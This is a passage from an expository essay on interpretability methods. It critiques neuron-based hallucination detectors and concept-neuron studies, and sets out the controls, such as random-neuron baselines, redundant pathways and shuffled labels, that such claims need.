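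The correlation result would be more informative with a baseline, such as the share of all 348,160 neurons that have a partner correlated above 0.7. If most do, the result describes the model in general more than the hallucination neurons. A correlation of 0.7 also means two neurons share only about half their variance, so the partner might be a noticeably worse detector. Cavus and colleagues describe their limits as rules of thumb.

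Another check is to run the search on different datasets and compare the neurons it selects. The trivia and biomedical sets shared four neurons, whereas random sets of that size would almost never share any. The biomedical and web-search sets shared none. Even so, the biomedical probe detected hallucinations on web searches with an AUROC of 0.65, and the trivia probe reached 0.87 on biomedical questions. The signal carries over between datasets more than the selected neurons do, as one would expect if many different neurons reflect it.

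The remaining check was to set the nine trivia neurons to zero. This lowered the model's accuracy from 49.6 to 47.2 per cent, a statistically significant drop. Setting random neurons from the same layers to zero lowered it to 48.2 per cent, more than half as large a drop. Cavus and colleagues conclude that the trivia neurons have a causal effect beyond that of random neurons, but their significance test compared the result only with no intervention. The drop is also odd, because removing neurons that promote hallucination should make answers more accurate. The researchers acknowledge that they did not rule out general damage to the model.

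### Detection, use and what interventions can settle

Even an accurate and stable detector doesn't show that the model uses the detected information. A probe needs only a correlation between the activity and the label, so it can detect information about a word that stays in the residual stream for many layers without affecting any later computation.

An intervention tests whether the chosen neurons affect the model's output by changing their activity. The change should have a larger effect than the same change to other neurons. *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026) compares each group of concept neurons with five random groups of the same size. With only five random groups, the lowest possible p-value for one concept is 1/6, so the study combines the ranks across concepts. If the chosen group ranked first for each of four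 concepts, the probability of this happening by chance would be (1/6)⁴, or less than 0.1 per cent.

An intervention with no effect is hard to interpret, because models often have backup routes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A model copies its input, 0 or 1, to two neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Setting either neuron to zero changes nothing, because the other still provides the answer. A researcher who zeroes one neuron at a time would conclude that the model uses neither. One who looks for the smallest sufficient set would find A alone or B alone, with no way to choose between them. Setting either neuron to 1 when the input is 0 does change the output, which reveals both routes. But that works because we know in advance which neurons to test. In a large model, the backups may be in several layers, as with the neurons that predict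 a word after "an".

An intervention that changes the output can also mislead, by activating a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Suppose neuron 1 is 1 on text about cheese and 0 elsewhere, but has no effect on later layers. Neuron 2 would strongly affect the output if active, but it is 0 on all ordinary text. The score along the direction that weights the two neurons equally is 0.71 on cheese and 0 elsewhere, so the direction detects cheese perfectly. Copying the cheese component along this direction into another token changes that token's activity from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), which activates neuron 2 and changes the output. The direction passes both the detection test and the intervention test, although the model never uses it on ordinary text. Changing each neuron separately would expose the problem here, but in a subspace of a real layer the inactive part may be spread over thousands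 of coordinates.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concludes that researchers should report every explanation that fits the evidence instead of picking one. For a concept detector, this means claiming that a group of neurons is sufficient to detect the concept. Researchers should not claim that it is the only such group, or that the model relies on it, until they have run tests that could have disproved those claims.

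### Which controls population averaging has passed

Wu and colleagues ran some of these controls and not others.

| Control | Did they run it? |
|---|---|
| Separate test text | Yes, on the same subject as the training text |
| Results for every layer, not only the best | Yes, for the example words |
| Similar negatives | Partly: "cheese", "cake" and "cheesecake", and stories without the schema |
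| Untrained network | Only for small RNNs, comparing the variety of chunks and not detection |
| Intervention | Yes, grafting and freezing |
| Intervention on random neurons | No |
| Arbitrary or shuffled labels | No |
| Repeated searches on resampled examples | No |

For the word detectors, overlap between the training and test passages is a greater concern than luck in the search, because a lucky chunk would fail on the test passage. Both passages contain sentences that begin with "Cheesecake", "The crust of cheesecake" and "Every bite of cheesecake". The model processed each sentence separately, so the activation vectors at "cheesecake" in these sentences are identical in the two passages, in every layer. Since a chunk's ball contains all its training examples, the detector cannot miss these repeats, which account for 5 of the 21 occurrences of "cheesecake" in the test passage. A test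 passage without shared openings would remove this advantage.

Detecting a single word is also a control task in Hewitt and Liang's sense, since the label depends only on which word it is. A harder control would test the method's capacity to memorise by using an arbitrary concept of unrelated words, such as "crackers", "bite" and "however". Population averaging would probably do badly, because a single ball around the average of three unrelated words would include many other words. Poor performance here would count in the method's favour, because it would show that the method cannot fit arbitrary labels.

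Two more controls would need little work. Because population averaging depends on the choice of coordinates, a researcher could randomly rotate the saved activation vectors and repeat the procedure. If the rotated version detected words equally well, the original subpopulation would not be special. The researcher could also keep LLaMA's embeddings, randomise the layers above them and run the tests again. Word detection would probably survive, since a random network also keeps words distinct. The story test would be more informative, because if chunks from the randomised model could still separate the stories with the schema from the controls, the difference would lie in their vocabulary rather than in anything LLaMA had learned about narrative.
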